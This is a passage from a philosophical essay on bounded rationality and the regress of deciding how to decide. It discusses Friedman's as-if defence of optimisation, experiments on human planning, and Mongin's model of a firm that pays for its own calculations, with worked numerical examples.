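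King mistakenly puts the average at 32. The string has 128 symbols, so *e* should appear about 8 times. A commenter also noticed that different strings can have the same scrambled form, in which case there is no single original. A scrambling function that gave every string a different scrambled form would fix this. Neither mistake affects the main point, which is that the best guess for this string is 10 but the best policy gives 8.

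In the box example, always looking is the best policy the agent can follow, even though looking never turns out to be the best act. If B holds $24, she would have done best to take it unopened and save the $3. If B is empty, she would have done best to take A without looking. Picking the best act each time would bring in $17 on average, but she can't do that because she doesn't know in advance what is in B.

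Does she then act wrongly every time? King would refuse to judge the act at all, since he thinks that only whole policies can be boundedly rational. Railton is willing to judge it. He considers a disposition to help quickly in emergencies, which will sometimes lead a person to do something worse than she would have done after some thought. He says that she is right to have the disposition but that the act is still wrong, and he declines to redefine a right act as one that comes from the best disposition. Thorstad also evaluates acts separately from ways of deliberating. On his view, a person can sensibly book a hotel by satisficing and still end up with a booking that was not rational, because the effort she saves counts only in favour of the method. He adds that a maximising standard doesn't require anyone to calculate what would maximise.

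Railton and Thorstad seem right that we can often judge the single act, as long as we say whether we are judging it by its actual results or by what the agent could expect. (Looking in the box is also the best act when judged by what she could expect.) This disagreement doesn't affect the regress, because all three accept that the best policy can sometimes lead to an inferior act. An agent who refuses to accept this will want to know each time whether she is facing an exception. She can find out only by thinking, which means she no longer responds quickly. Railton notes that people can refine their dispositions to catch some of the exceptions, but that every refinement has a drawback of its own.

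### Screwed-down lids

Calculation has done poorly so far, partly because the two boxes never change. Suppose now that on a fraction *p* of occasions the lid of box B is screwed down, and looking inside takes $8 worth of time instead of $3. Knowing what is in B raises the average payoff by $5, from $12 to $17, so looking is worthwhile when it takes $3 worth of time but not when it takes $8 worth.

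An agent who looks every time, whatever the lid is like, now averages

17 − 3(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 14 − 5*p*.

The calculator pays her $1 each time, looks when the lid is loose and takes B unopened when it isn't. She averages

14(1 − *p*) + 12*p* − 1 = 13 − 2*p*.

An agent who never looks still gets $12. Habitual looking is the best of these three policies when *p* is below 1/3, calculation is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and never looking is best above 1/2.

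Suppose a fourth agent hates hunting for a screwdriver, so she looks in the box when the lid is loose and doesn't bother when it is screwed down. She does no sums. She averages 14 − 2*p*, which is always a dollar more than the calculator. When some lids are loose and others are screwed down, she does better than the other three.

| Share of lids screwed down | Always looks | Calculates each time | Never looks | Responds to the lid without calculating |
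|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14.00 | $13.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 |
| 0.2 | $13.00 | $12.60 | $12.00 | $13.60 |
| 0.4 | $12.00 | $12.20 | $12.00 | $13.20 |
| 0.6 | $11.00 | $11.80 | $12.00 | $12.80 |

Calculation is worth its cost in the middle of the range, where neither fixed habit suits enough of the occasions. It never beats the better habit by more than 20 cents here, because calculating costs a dollar. If it cost 10 cents, calculation would beat both habits whenever *p* was between 1/30 and 0.95.

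The agent who hates screwdrivers may not keep her advantage, because her reluctance only happens to set in at the right point. If all the prizes became ten times larger and the lids stayed the same, looking in B would be worth $50, and she would lose $42 each time a screwed-down lid put her off. The agent who calculates would notice the change and open the box. A disposition can respond to costs with very little computation, but only to the costs it is sensitive to, so an agent who expects unfamiliar conditions may do well to calculate. The as-if defence of optimisation depends on whether we should expect real agents to have dispositions as well adjusted as hers.

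Even where calculating is worthwhile, adding further levels of calculation isn't. When *p* is 0.4, the calculator averages $12.20. If she also calculated each time whether to calculate, she would average $11.20, less than if she never looked. The best of the three policies is to calculate whether to look without first calculating whether to calculate. So the calculator, too, can simply have her policy and needn't have reasoned her way to it.

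### What a defender of calculation must add

It doesn't follow from any of this that rational agents must compute the optimum. An optimising theory says that a rational agent follows the best deliberation policy available to her. To get from there to the claim that she calculates which policy is best, we need another premise:

*A deliberation policy is rational only if the agent has calculated that it is best.*

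This is the inheritance premise applied to policies instead of acts, and it produces the regress in the same way. Without that premise, we can still ask whether a higher level of calculation would be worthwhile, but the answer can be no.

A defender of calculation might prefer a weaker claim, such as that people rarely find good policies except by calculating. This is an empirical claim that may be true of some problems. It would give people a reason to do some calculating about how to think, but not at every level, because each level takes time and effort that the benefits soon fail to justify.

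The stronger premise is hard to defend by pointing to the benefits of calculation. When all the lids are loose, it implies that the habitual looker, who makes $14, is not rational. Nor is the agent who calculates once each time and makes $13, since she hasn't calculated whether to calculate. If she does that as well, she makes $12 and still hasn't met the requirement. The more she does to meet it, the worse she does by her own standards. Anyone who keeps the premise therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on payoffs, perhaps that an agent who has the best policy only by luck deserves no credit for following it.

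## The defence that agents behave as if they optimise

The agent who hates hunting for a screwdriver opens the box exactly when it is worth opening. An economist who assumed that she weighs the cost and benefit of each look would predict all her choices correctly, even though she doesn't calculate anything. The as-if defence of optimisation relies on agents like her. Its supporters hold that an optimising model is acceptable when agents behave as though they optimised, whatever goes on in their heads.

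Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave this defence in 1948, long before Savage published his worry about the digit of pi. They wanted to explain why the same people buy insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which increase it. They proposed that people maximise expected utility, and that as people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them over some ranges of wealth and more over others. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes the objection they expected, that nobody consults a wiggly utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. They replied that people only have to choose "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the only proper test is whether the theory's forecasts are accurate enough for the purpose.

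They compared the gambler to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls and could solve them in an instant. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow get much the same results.

Friedman added another example in a 1953 essay on method. The leaves on a tree grow as if each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as it could get, given the positions of its neighbours. This predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side, unless something shades it. Leaves cannot calculate the best position or move to it. They grow where there is light to feed them, and the result is the same as if they had planned it. Friedman thought firms similarly behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until a further unit would add as much to costs as to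 revenue.

### Forecasting a choice and justifying it

The as-if defence can be read as a predictive claim, that the model forecasts what agents do, or as a normative claim, that what they do is rational. The predictive claim holds for Friedman's leaves, but the normative claim doesn't apply to them, because a leaf is neither rational nor irrational.

People can also be predictably irrational. A psychologist can predict that the people in Simon's experiment will look for a pattern in the random sequence of X's and O's, even though they would do better by always saying X.

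The regress is meant to show that no finite agent can do what an optimising theory of rationality demands. Friedman argued that we can predict agents' behaviour by assuming that they optimise, but successful predictions don't show that agents can meet that demand. The normative claim that rationality requires only optimal behaviour does answer the regress, if it is true, because an agent can behave optimally without computing the optimum. Anyone who uses Friedman's argument against the regress therefore has to show how the predictive claim supports the normative one.

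In 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that the axioms of expected utility theory are so appealing that people would not deliberately violate them, and they took this as a reason to think that people usually obey them. Starmer points out that this follows only if people rarely act against principles they accept. That may be true, but to support it we would probably need a theory of how people's minds work when they choose, which the as-if approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

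To infer from successful forecasts that agents are rational, we need a reason to expect that they will keep matching the model. The utilities and costs in the model must also be the agent's own, not just numbers that make the model fit. If both conditions hold, the policy that is best in the model is also best for the agent, and she follows it.

The model must also include the time and effort of thinking, which the billiard example leaves out. The omission matters little if the player has practised so much that he shoots without thinking. But a model of the retirement saver has to count the hours she spends on her spreadsheet. The defence's answer to the regress is that she deliberates as if she had found the best way to deliberate. Mongin objects that treating this time and effort as part of the economist's description only moves the difficulty from the agent to the economist.

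### Practice and selection

Friedman chose an expert billiards player as his example, so the player's skill is unsurprising. Players become expert by taking thousands of shots and seeing within seconds whether each one worked. An agent who opens boxes all day gets similar feedback, since she can feel how long a screwed-down lid takes. But the saver makes her decision once a year and finds out how well she did when she retires. Practice is a reason to expect near-optimal policies only when agents discover their mistakes often, and soon enough to correct them.

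Friedman also argued that a firm may set its prices by habit or even at random, but will prosper and grow if they happen to be the prices a profit maximiser would set. Otherwise, it will shrink unless someone keeps putting money into it. The economist Armen Alchian had made a milder claim three years earlier, as *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out. He said only that selection favours firms that do better than others, and those firms may still be far from the best possible.

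The boxes show how large the difference can be. Suppose 40% of the lids are screwed down and everyone either never looks, averaging $12, or calculates each time, averaging $12.20. Selection then favours those who calculate. Someone who responded to the lid without calculating would average $13.20, but selection can't favour that policy if nobody follows it.

Selection also takes time. Suppose each group grows in proportion to its average payoff and the calculators start as 1% of the population. The ratio of calculators to others then grows by about 1.7% a round, so calculators make up 5% of the population after 100 rounds and half after about 280. If the lids change before then, most people will still be following the worse policy.

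Sidney Winter, who later brought the regress into economics, examined Friedman's argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an evolving industry to see whether selection would lead to profit-maximising behaviour. As he recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), the answer depended on several assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned.

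Later economists found cases in which selection works against maximisers. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms large enough to affect one another's profits. Suppose two firms each make $10 million when both maximise. If one of them floods the market, it makes $8 million and its rival makes $5 million. It gives up $2 million, but it will survive if only the stronger firm does. Luck can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, luck accounts for more and more of the very best results, and selection can end up favouring less skilled firms.

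Selection can produce good policies, but we need to know something about the environment before we can expect it to. The same is true of ways of reasoning. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, explain that researchers expect human reasoning to be close to optimal because it has been under selection pressure, just as behaviour has. But selection could only favour ways of reasoning that worked in past conditions. Looking for patterns helps someone who is hunting animals or watching the weather, but it loses money in a laboratory where the sequence is random. Selection is also weaker for savers than for firms. A firm that misjudges its costs may go bankrupt, but a person who saves too little is only poorer in old age, usually after she has raised any children who might copy her.

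### Costs that fit any behaviour

Suppose all the lids are loose, so that looking in the box costs $3 and would raise the agent's average, after that cost, from $12 to $14. She never looks. An economist could defend this apparent mistake by saying that she finds opening boxes tedious, so each look really costs her $6. Looking would then lower her average to $11, so she is right not to look. If another agent insists on opening lids that take $8 worth of time to unscrew, perhaps she enjoys using a screwdriver and the net cost is only $4. If an agent opens boxes only on Tuesdays, the economist could infer that she dislikes opening them on other days.

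We can do this for any behaviour at all. Let *G*(*π*) be the average prize money from following policy *π*, and let *C*(*π*) be the cost of the thinking and looking it involves, so that

*V*(*π*) = *G*(*π*) − *C*(*π*).

The prize money is always between $0 and $24. If we set the cost of whatever policy the agent follows at zero and the cost of every other policy at $25, her policy is worth at least $0 and every other policy is worth −$1 or less. Her behaviour is then optimal whatever she does, so calling it optimal adds nothing to a description of what she does.

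An as-if defence with costs this flexible would be useless against the regress. The critic doubts that finite agents choose well, and we can't reassure him by using a standard that nobody could fail to meet. (The same goes for utilities, since we could just as easily say that the agent gets a thrill from not knowing what is in the box.)

The remedy is to measure her cost of looking in some other way. We could time how long she takes to look and multiply by her hourly wage. Or we could offer to pay her to open a box when she can't keep the contents or learn anything useful from them. If the least she will accept is $3, looking costs her $3, and never looking is a mistake that loses her an average of $2 each time.

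We can instead estimate the cost from one set of choices and use it to forecast others. Suppose we explain the agent's reluctance to look by a cost of $6 and then make all the prizes ten times larger. Knowing what is in box B is now worth $50, so we forecast that she will look. If she doesn't, we could raise our estimate to more than $50, but the forecast would still have failed.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, give an example of the difference between fitting choices and predicting them. Cumulative prospect theory, a descendant of expected utility theory, adjusts both the probabilities and the payoffs before combining them. It has five adjustable parameters. When researchers chose the values that best fitted people's choices between 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched the majority's choice 99% of the time. With the values from the study that introduced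 the theory, it predicted only 75% of majority choices. A simple rule with no adjustable parameters, which compares gambles on one feature at a time, predicted 85%.

The problem is harder because people may really differ in how much they dislike thinking. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso estimates each person's costs of planning, including a cost for looking further into the future, and shows that planning which looks poor may be optimal once we count these costs. This may well be true of some people, but a person who simply forgets to consider later steps would also seem to have a high cost of looking ahead. To tell the two apart, we would need to see whether a person's estimated cost on one task predicts what she does on another, or whether a reminder is enough to make her look further.

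Besides the cost of thinking, a modeller has to choose how someone who stops planning halfway through a problem values the part she hasn't explored. Godara and Alemán assume she values it as if she would keep taking the option that looks best at that moment, without learning anything more. They note that an earlier model by the psychologist Frederick Callaway and his colleagues assumes she would act at random. These assumptions can lead to different optimal plans even when the cost of thinking is the same, so we should want independent evidence for them too.

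### The missing process

Berg and Gigerenzer mainly object that as-if models do not explain how people decide. According to prospect theory, a person choosing among several gambles transforms the probabilities and payoffs of each one, multiplies each probability by its payoff, adds up the results for each gamble, and picks the gamble with the highest total. Hardly anyone believes that people do this. Berg and Gigerenzer describe the history of such theories as a "repair program", in which economists add another transformation whenever people's choices contradict the formula, but keep the weighing and adding. The agent in the new model often has a harder problem to solve than the agent in the old one, even though the new model was meant to be more realistic.

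Berg and Gigerenzer make the same complaint about Lipman, who argued in 1999 that we can describe an agent who cannot solve one problem as if she had solved a harder one. Lipman defends this by saying that the harder problem is part of how the economist represents her. Berg and Gigerenzer think this repeats Friedman's doctrine.

Forecasts can depend on how an agent decides, so the process matters even if, as Friedman could reply, he only promised forecasts. The agent who hates screwdrivers and the agent who calculates open the same boxes until the prizes grow. If we know only that they both behave as if they optimised, we can't tell which of them will adapt.

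Friedman's own example of a falling body illustrates this. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives good results for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and terrible ones for a feather. Friedman accepted that a hypothesis is incomplete until we say where it works. But we understand why the formula fails for the feather because we know about air resistance, a part of the process that the formula leaves out. Winter similarly thinks that a good theory of the firm would help us see when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption. Friedman thought that we could learn a formula's limits by trying it out, and that a more general theory might not be worth the trouble. This approach is reasonable for falling balls but less useful for decisions such as saving for retirement, where we can't try a policy out many times.

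A different reply comes from cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system: what problem it solves and why, what steps it uses, and what physical parts carry out those steps. We can work out from arithmetic what a cash register should display without knowing whether it has gears or a chip inside. On this view, an optimising model belongs at the first level and doesn't compete with a description of the steps. Godara and Alemán take this approach when they say that research on metareasoning usually describes the best solution and leaves open whether evolution, childhood development or the agent herself found it.

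This answers the complaint that the optimising model is incomplete, since nobody has to explain everything at once. It also suits the as-if defender, because whether an agent behaves optimally is a question at Marr's first level. But it does not show that the model is correct at that level. If a forecast fails, or an economist invents a cost to stop it from failing, he can't defend the model by saying that it was never meant to describe how agents decide.

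Berg and Gigerenzer are in some ways closer to the as-if defender than they sound. They complain that economists treat any violation of the axioms of rational choice as a mistake, with almost no evidence that people who violate them earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. They prefer to judge a strategy by how well it works in the environment where people use it, as we did with the habitual looker. But they also demand that we study the strategies people really use, and experimenters have found ways to do so.

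### Watching people deliberate

Thinking is hard to observe. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* explains that many ways of planning can lead to the same decision, and that people's reports of how they thought may be incomplete or wrong. So psychologists hide the information a person needs and reveal each piece only when she clicks on it. The order of her clicks gives a rough record of what she considered, although having to click may also change how she thinks.

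*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) used a task of this kind. A person sees a map of branching routes with a hidden reward at each location, and can click to reveal as many rewards as she likes before choosing a route. If each click costs her money, the experimenter sets the price of deliberating and doesn't need to guess it. This removes much of the freedom that made the as-if claim empty.

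Suppose an optimal planner in such a task knows that one route pays $4 and that another is equally likely to pay nothing or $10. For $1, she can click to find out what the second route pays. Without clicking, she would take the second route, worth $5 on average. If she clicks first, she can take the better route and average ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = $7, a gain of $2, so the click is worth its cost. If the known route pays $9 instead, clicking raises her average only from $9 to $9.50, so she should stop clicking. The best number of clicks therefore depends on what she finds, and she can't decide it in advance.

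In the first experiment, the optimal strategy predicted people's planning better than earlier models did. In the second, it also captured how people changed their planning when the environment changed. The second result matters more than a good fit in one environment, because a fixed habit that happened to suit the first task would probably have done worse in another.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, took this further in four experiments. They worked out the optimal strategies and compared them with simple rules that other researchers had proposed. One such rule is best-first search, in which a planner always extends the route that looks most promising so far. Best-first search was nearly optimal in some conditions but not in others, and people adjusted accordingly. Their planning was broadly consistent with the optimal model but not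 with any single simple rule, though it also departed from the model in systematic ways. Callaway and colleagues suggest that these departures might reflect further cognitive limits that nobody has identified yet. That is worth investigating, but until someone measures those limits separately, we should count the departures against the claim that people plan optimally.

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin measured how much people lose by stopping early. They gave people lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, each worth its answer in dollars. People missed the best option about 7% of the time with ten short sums and about 65% of the time with forty long ones. In the hardest condition, they earned about $7 less on average than the best option would have paid.

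These losses don't prove that people searched badly, because finding the best option takes effort. Suppose each sum costs *c* to work out and has an unknown value *v*. The best policy is to stop at the first option worth at least *r*, where

the average of max(*v* − *r*, 0) = *c*.

The left side is the expected gain from doing one more sum when you already have an option worth *r*. If all values from $0 to $20 are equally likely and each sum takes 40 cents' worth of effort, the target *r* is $16. If the sums are harder and take $2.50 worth of effort each, the target falls to $10. An agent who stops at the first option that meets the target is satisficing, but with a target that an optimiser would choose.

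Most people in the experiment did search one option at a time and stop when they reached a target. They were right to set lower targets when the sums were harder, but they also set higher targets for longer lists. Under the formula, the length of the list should not have mattered, because the expected gain from doing one more sum doesn't depend on how many others there are.

Laboratory tasks are short and unfamiliar, so it is useful to also study people doing something they have practised. Evan Russek and colleagues studied millions of moves in online chess, where thinking uses up a player's limited time. They used a chess program to estimate how much further calculation would improve the move in each position. Players spent longer on positions where it would help more, and the effect was larger for stronger players, as we would expect if practice improves deliberation policies. This shows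 that players are sensitive to the value of thinking, but not that they use their time optimally, since they could still be thinking for too long in every position.

In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) studied how people navigate a virtual maze. Everyone first learned a standard route. Some then had to reach various places by any route they liked, while others had to take new shortcuts. The researchers measured the mental effort of a plan by the information needed to depart from the familiar route. The people told to find shortcuts took shorter paths, but struck a worse balance between distance and effort than those who could choose. The longer route can therefore be the better policy for someone who already knows it. However, this measure of effort comes from a mathematical theory, not from anything participants gave up,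 so the conclusion depends on whether that theory is right.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) tested how far ahead people plan, using problems that required plans covering one to eight intermediate goals. People tended to plan about as far ahead as each problem required. This fits the idea that they save effort where they can, but it also raises the question of how they know how much planning a problem needs before they have done it. Perhaps they can tell from something visible on the problem's map.

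The same question affects the most demanding of the optimal models, Godara and Alemán's model of a person who repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. They prove that an optimal deliberator in this model thinks further only when doing so will change what she does next. Most of the situations she might plan for will never arise, so she can put off planning for each one until it does. In the model, each step of planning has a fixed result, which the best policy can take into account in advance. But a real person usually can't tell whether thinking will change her mind until she has done it. If she sometimes thinks and then does what she was going to do anyway, she may still be following the best policy available to her.

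Near-optimal behaviour is some evidence about the process behind it. If people think more when thinking is worth more, across several environments, then something in them responds to the benefits of thinking and to the time and effort it takes. They probably aren't calculating the optimum. In Godara and Alemán's task, the number of possible states of a plan grows so fast that even they have to settle for approximate solutions. People are unlikely to solve such problems in their heads before each choice, so those who come close to the optimum have probably found a method that takes less computation. That is what the as-if defence needs, at least for the tasks where people come close.

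We can't tell from the results what that easier method is. A person in the clicking task might estimate how much each click could improve her choice, or she might just keep clicking until a route looks good enough and lower her standards when clicks are expensive. She might have learned her rule during the experiment or already had it. One test would be to raise the price of a click tenfold without telling her how the best strategy changes. If she has only learned how many clicks are usually worth making, she will click too much until she learns from her losses. If her rule takes account of the price, she will click less straight away.

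## Mongin's argument that optimising undermines itself

The as-if defence assumes that there is still a best way to behave once we count the time and effort of thinking. Mongin gives a reason to doubt this. Simon and many other critics of optimisation hold that people can be rational without optimising, but they accept that optimising is one way of being rational. Mongin calls this the conciliatory account, and he thinks these critics concede too much because optimising is sometimes irrational.

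In *L'optimisation est-elle un critère de rationalité individuelle ?*, Mongin (1992) treated the regress as only one of three objections and said that none was decisive alone. One of the other two was that reasonable people can have circular preferences, for instance if they compare job offers by asking which is better on most counts. The other was that the axioms economists use to define optimising choices don't show that anyone ought to optimise. By 2000 he had decided that these two objections prove only that rational people need not optimise, which left the regress as his one significant argument that optimising can be irrational. He presents this argument with a model of a firm, a simpler version of a framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988.

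### A firm that pays for its calculations

The firm uses only labour. It observes the wage *w* and then chooses an output *d*. Let *U*(*w*, *d*) be its profit before it pays for any calculation. A rule *r* assigns an output to each wage, and the best rule, *r*₁\*, gives the most profitable output at every wage:

*U*(*w*, *r*₁\*(*w*)) = the maximum, over all outputs *d*, of *U*(*w*, *d*).

This is the level-one problem. But the firm employs programmers to work out its output, and pays them the same wage as its other workers. Let *C*₁(*w*, *r*) be the cost of using rule *r* at wage *w*. At level two, the firm takes this cost into account, so at each wage it picks the rule *r* that maximises

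*U*(*w*, *r*(*w*)) − *C*₁(*w*, *r*).

The rule it picks is *r*₂\*(*w*). While *r*₁\* assigns an output to each wage, *r*₂\* assigns a rule. That rule need not be *r*₁\*, since another may be so much cheaper to use that the firm does better with it.

Level-two rules have their own costs, *C*₂, which enter the calculation only at level three, and so on for each higher level. Mongin calls these optimisation problems programmes, and none of them automatically includes its own cost.

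*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises the same difficulty for metareasoning in artificial intelligence, and adds that the higher-level problem is typically harder than the lower-level one. For example, Mongin's firm, with two possible wages and two possible outputs, has 4 rules to choose from at level one, 16 at level two, 256 at level three and 65,536 at level four.

The model is deliberately simple. It counts the cost of solving a problem but not the cost of formulating it, which would include finding out what the options are and how profitable each would be. The firm also never considers giving up optimisation for some other method, such as satisficing. Mongin thinks a firm could make that switch, and could later replace the new method too, but he finds this much harder to analyse.

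### Why the rules never settle

By Mongin's test, the firm's regress is harmless at wage *w* if it settles, which means that from some level *n* onwards, each level recommends the rule found at the level below:

*r*ₙ₊₁\*(*w*) = *r*ₙ\*.

He then assumes that a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it includes. If *r* has more distinct values than *r*′, then at every level and every wage,

*C*ₙ(*w*, *r*) > *C*ₙ(*w*, *r*′).

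The cheapest rules are therefore constant ones, which give the same answer whatever the wage.

Suppose the firm should produce different amounts at different wages, so the best level-one rule, *r*₁\*, is not constant. At level two, the firm can compare *r*₁\* with a constant rule that always gives the output *r*₁\* gives at today's wage. Both rules lead to the same output today, but the constant one costs less, so it replaces *r*₁\*. This happens at every wage. The best level-two rule, *r*₂\*, therefore assigns different constant rules to low and high wages, so it is not constant either. At level three, it is replaced by a cheaper level-two rule that assigns the same constant rule to every wage. The argument repeats at each level, so Mongin concludes that either *r*₁\* is constant or the regress never settles at any wage.

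Mongin gives no figures, but we can supply some, in thousands of dollars. At a low wage, an output of 10 earns 100 and an output of 5 earns 60. At a high wage, 10 earns 30 and 5 earns 50. The best level-one rule is to produce 10 when the wage is low and 5 when it is high. Suppose a rule with two outputs costs 8 to use and a constant rule costs 2. (In Mongin's firm these costs would rise with the wage, but the winners would be the same here as long as constant rules stayed cheaper.)

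At the low wage, the two-output rule nets 100 − 8 = 92 and "always 10" nets 100 − 2 = 98. At the high wage, the two-output rule nets 50 − 8 = 42 and "always 5" nets 50 − 2 = 48. A constant rule does better at each wage, but the constant differs, so *r*₂\* has two values.

If costs at the next level are again 8 and 2, *r*₂\* is worth 98 − 8 = 90 at the low wage. A level-two rule that assigns "always 10" to both wages is worth 98 − 2 = 96 and displaces it. At the high wage, a level-two rule that assigns "always 5" to both wages is worth 46, against 40 for *r*₂\*, and displaces it. Level four displaces both of these rules in the same way.

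### Which instability matters

The rule changes from level to level in this example, but the firm always produces 10 when the wage is low and 5 when it is high.

The new rules add little. Suppose a plant manager receives an order on a day when the wage is low. At level one, the order is to produce 10 if the wage is low and 5 if it is high. At level two, it is to produce 10 whatever the wage. At level three, it is to follow the rule "produce 10 whatever the wage", whatever the wage. She would produce 10 that day under any of these orders.

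Whether this regress is vicious depends on which of Mongin's statements of the test we use. It is vicious by his formal definition, which compares rules. His general statement compares decisions instead, so if a decision is an output, the regress is harmless from the start.

A firm that had to find the final rule before producing anything would never start. At a cost of 2 for each further level, it would have spent all the profit it can make at the high wage by level 26. Both would be true even if every level led to the same rule.

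Behaviour can also change if some outputs are harder to calculate than others. Suppose we add 45 to the cost of any rule that can return 10, perhaps because a larger run needs a detailed schedule. The table lists each rule's value at level two.

| Rule | Low wage | High wage | Low wage, with the extra cost | High wage, with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if low, 5 if high | 92 | 42 | 47 | −3 |
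| Always 10 | 98 | 28 | 53 | −17 |
| Always 5 | 58 | 48 | 58 | 48 |
| 5 if low, 10 if high | 52 | 22 | 7 | −23 |

With the extra cost, "always 5" beats "always 10" at the low wage by 58 to 53, so the firm cuts its output from 10 to 5. Optimising at level two has overturned the result of optimising at level one.

However, "always 5" is now best at both wages, so *r*₂\* is constant. If level-two rules cost 8 and 2 as before, level three leads to *r*₂\* again, and so does every later level if costs there follow the same pattern. The regress has settled, even though the best level-one rule was not constant. Mongin's assumption still holds, since the two-output rules now cost 53, more than "always 10" at 47 or "always 5" at 2. His conclusion therefore needs a further condition, which he may have had in mind when he wrote that his assumption applies "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal).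 The simplest such condition is that all constant rules at the same level cost the same.

With that condition, his proof works, but all the instability is in the rules, and the firm's output can never change. Constant rules that cost the same differ only in what they prescribe, so at each wage the firm picks the one that prescribes what the level below already did. It therefore goes on producing whatever was best at level one.

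Thorstad reads Mongin as finding a solution only when the agent's procedure is constant, and objects that such procedures are typically irrational because they ignore evidence. With the extra cost, the regress settles on a procedure that ignores the wage. But ignoring the wage isn't irrational here, because responding to the low wage would bring in 40 more and cost 45 more. In the original example, the firm uses a constant rule each day and still responds to the wage, because it picks a different constant rule when the wage is different.

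### Output that keeps changing

Could the output itself go on changing forever? It could if the costs were peculiar enough. Take the low wage and start from level two, where "always 5" leads by 58 to 53. Suppose that at level three it costs 2 to use a rule that leads to 10 and 12 to use one that leads to 5. Then 10 leads by 51 to 46. Now switch the costs at level four, and 5 leads by 44 to 39. If the costs keep switching, so does the output. (Rules with more than one value have to cost more than 12, to satisfy Mongin's assumption.)

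This regress would be vicious by either version of the test, and nobody could say which output the firm should choose if it had to follow the highest level. But it is hard to think of a reason why costs would alternate like this. The firm's profits also fall by 7 per level, and by level eleven even the better output makes a loss.

The losses don't depend only on these particular numbers. A lead of 5 becomes a deficit of 5 only if the firm pays 10 more for the output that was ahead. If the advice keeps reversing forever and the leads never fall below some fixed amount, the total cost of either output grows without limit and eventually exceeds any profit the firm could make. If the total cost stays finite, the leads must shrink towards zero, and after a while it hardly matters which output the firm chooses.

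### Choosing a rule before seeing the wage

Mongin points out that the same wage affects the costs at every level of his model, and that the regress would have a completely different character if it didn't. It also matters that the firm knows the wage when it picks a rule. If the wage is low, the firm gains nothing from a rule that also covers high wages, so it is bound to prefer a cheaper rule that doesn't.

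Most firms, though, adopt a routine first and find out later what conditions it has to deal with. Suppose the firm must choose its rule in advance, at the original costs, and the two wages are equally likely. The two-output rule then brings in, on average,

½ × 100 + ½ × 50 − 8 = 67.

"Always 10" brings in 63 and "always 5" brings in 53, so the two-output rule is now the best. It stays the best as long as the chance of a low wage is between 15% and 70%. At a higher level, the firm can't replace this rule with one constant rule for low wages and another for high ones, because it doesn't yet know which wage it will face. The firm can still ask whether choosing the rule was worth the effort, but Mongin's proof no longer gives it a reason to change the rule.

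The assumption about cost is also less plausible for some rules than for others. The rule "divide 1,000 by the wage" gives a different output for every wage and takes one line of code, while finding the best constant output might take a team of programmers a week. The assumption also has to hold at every level, though a difference of a cent is enough to displace a rule. If all level-two rules were free, the firm could keep *r*₂\* without losing anything, and the regress could stop there. However, Mongin says that other assumptions, just as easy to formulate, would also keep the regress from settling, at least at some wages.

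### Reflective coherence

Mongin expects defenders of optimisation to dismiss the regress, and he answers them with an idea he calls reflective coherence. An application of a principle is reflectively coherent if we reach the same conclusions whether we apply the principle only to the circumstances or also to our way of applying it. He objects that optimisation sometimes fails this test. He compares this failure to trying to create a tolerant society by killing everyone who is intolerant, a method that may work but violates the ideal it was meant to serve.

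Mongin accepts that reflective coherence may be irrelevant to an economist who only wants accurate forecasts, and he thinks this explains why Simon never discussed the regress. But anyone who asks whether optimising is rational is asking for good reasons to do it. If applying optimising to itself leads us to another way of deciding, he says, we have a good reason to give up optimising in those circumstances.

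This is a fair answer, but the firm in the original example is not much like the tolerant killer. When the firm optimises its own methods, it finds a cheaper way to produce the same output and still achieves everything it was aiming at. The case with the extra cost is closer, because the firm learns that producing 10 was a mistake. But the mistake was to ignore the cost of calculation, and the firm corrected it by optimising again. The principle undermines itself endlessly only in the case where the costs alternate.

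Another defender might say that people reason at only a few levels, so nobody can tell whether the regress would settle. Perhaps people can't even say what they would be choosing between at level nine. Mongin replies that infinitely many steps might fit into a finite time, and that this defender has no grounds to call optimising rational. She has accepted that its rationality depends on reflective coherence, and by her own account nobody can tell whether optimising is coherent.

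Her reply might still be enough if she only wants to resist Mongin's conclusion. If nobody can tell whether the regress settles, he hasn't shown that it doesn't.

Another defence of optimisation is that all principles of choice have the same problem. Mongin agrees that they all lead to a regress, but this counts against them all only if every infinite regress is absurd, as Ryle thought. If the claim is that they all lead to a regress that never settles, he replies that this is a weak defence, because it would make optimisation no better justified than its rivals. He also thinks the claim is false, because a firm could optimise up to some level and from then on always keep the rule from the level below, so that its rules would stop changing by design.

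Mongin admits that such a routine might be grossly inefficient, but treats efficiency as a separate question. In that case, settling can't count for much in a routine's favour. A firm that always produces 5 out of stubbornness also has a rule that never changes, and at the low wage in the original example it brings in 58 instead of 98. If the firm's routine is to optimise up to level two and then stop, someone who cares about profit could recommend it because the levels above would add costs without changing the output.

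### The economist's version of the regress

Mongin has another answer to the point that people reason at only a few levels. It is aimed at economists who defend optimisation as Friedman does, to whom it doesn't matter whether the costs at level nine mean anything to the firm.

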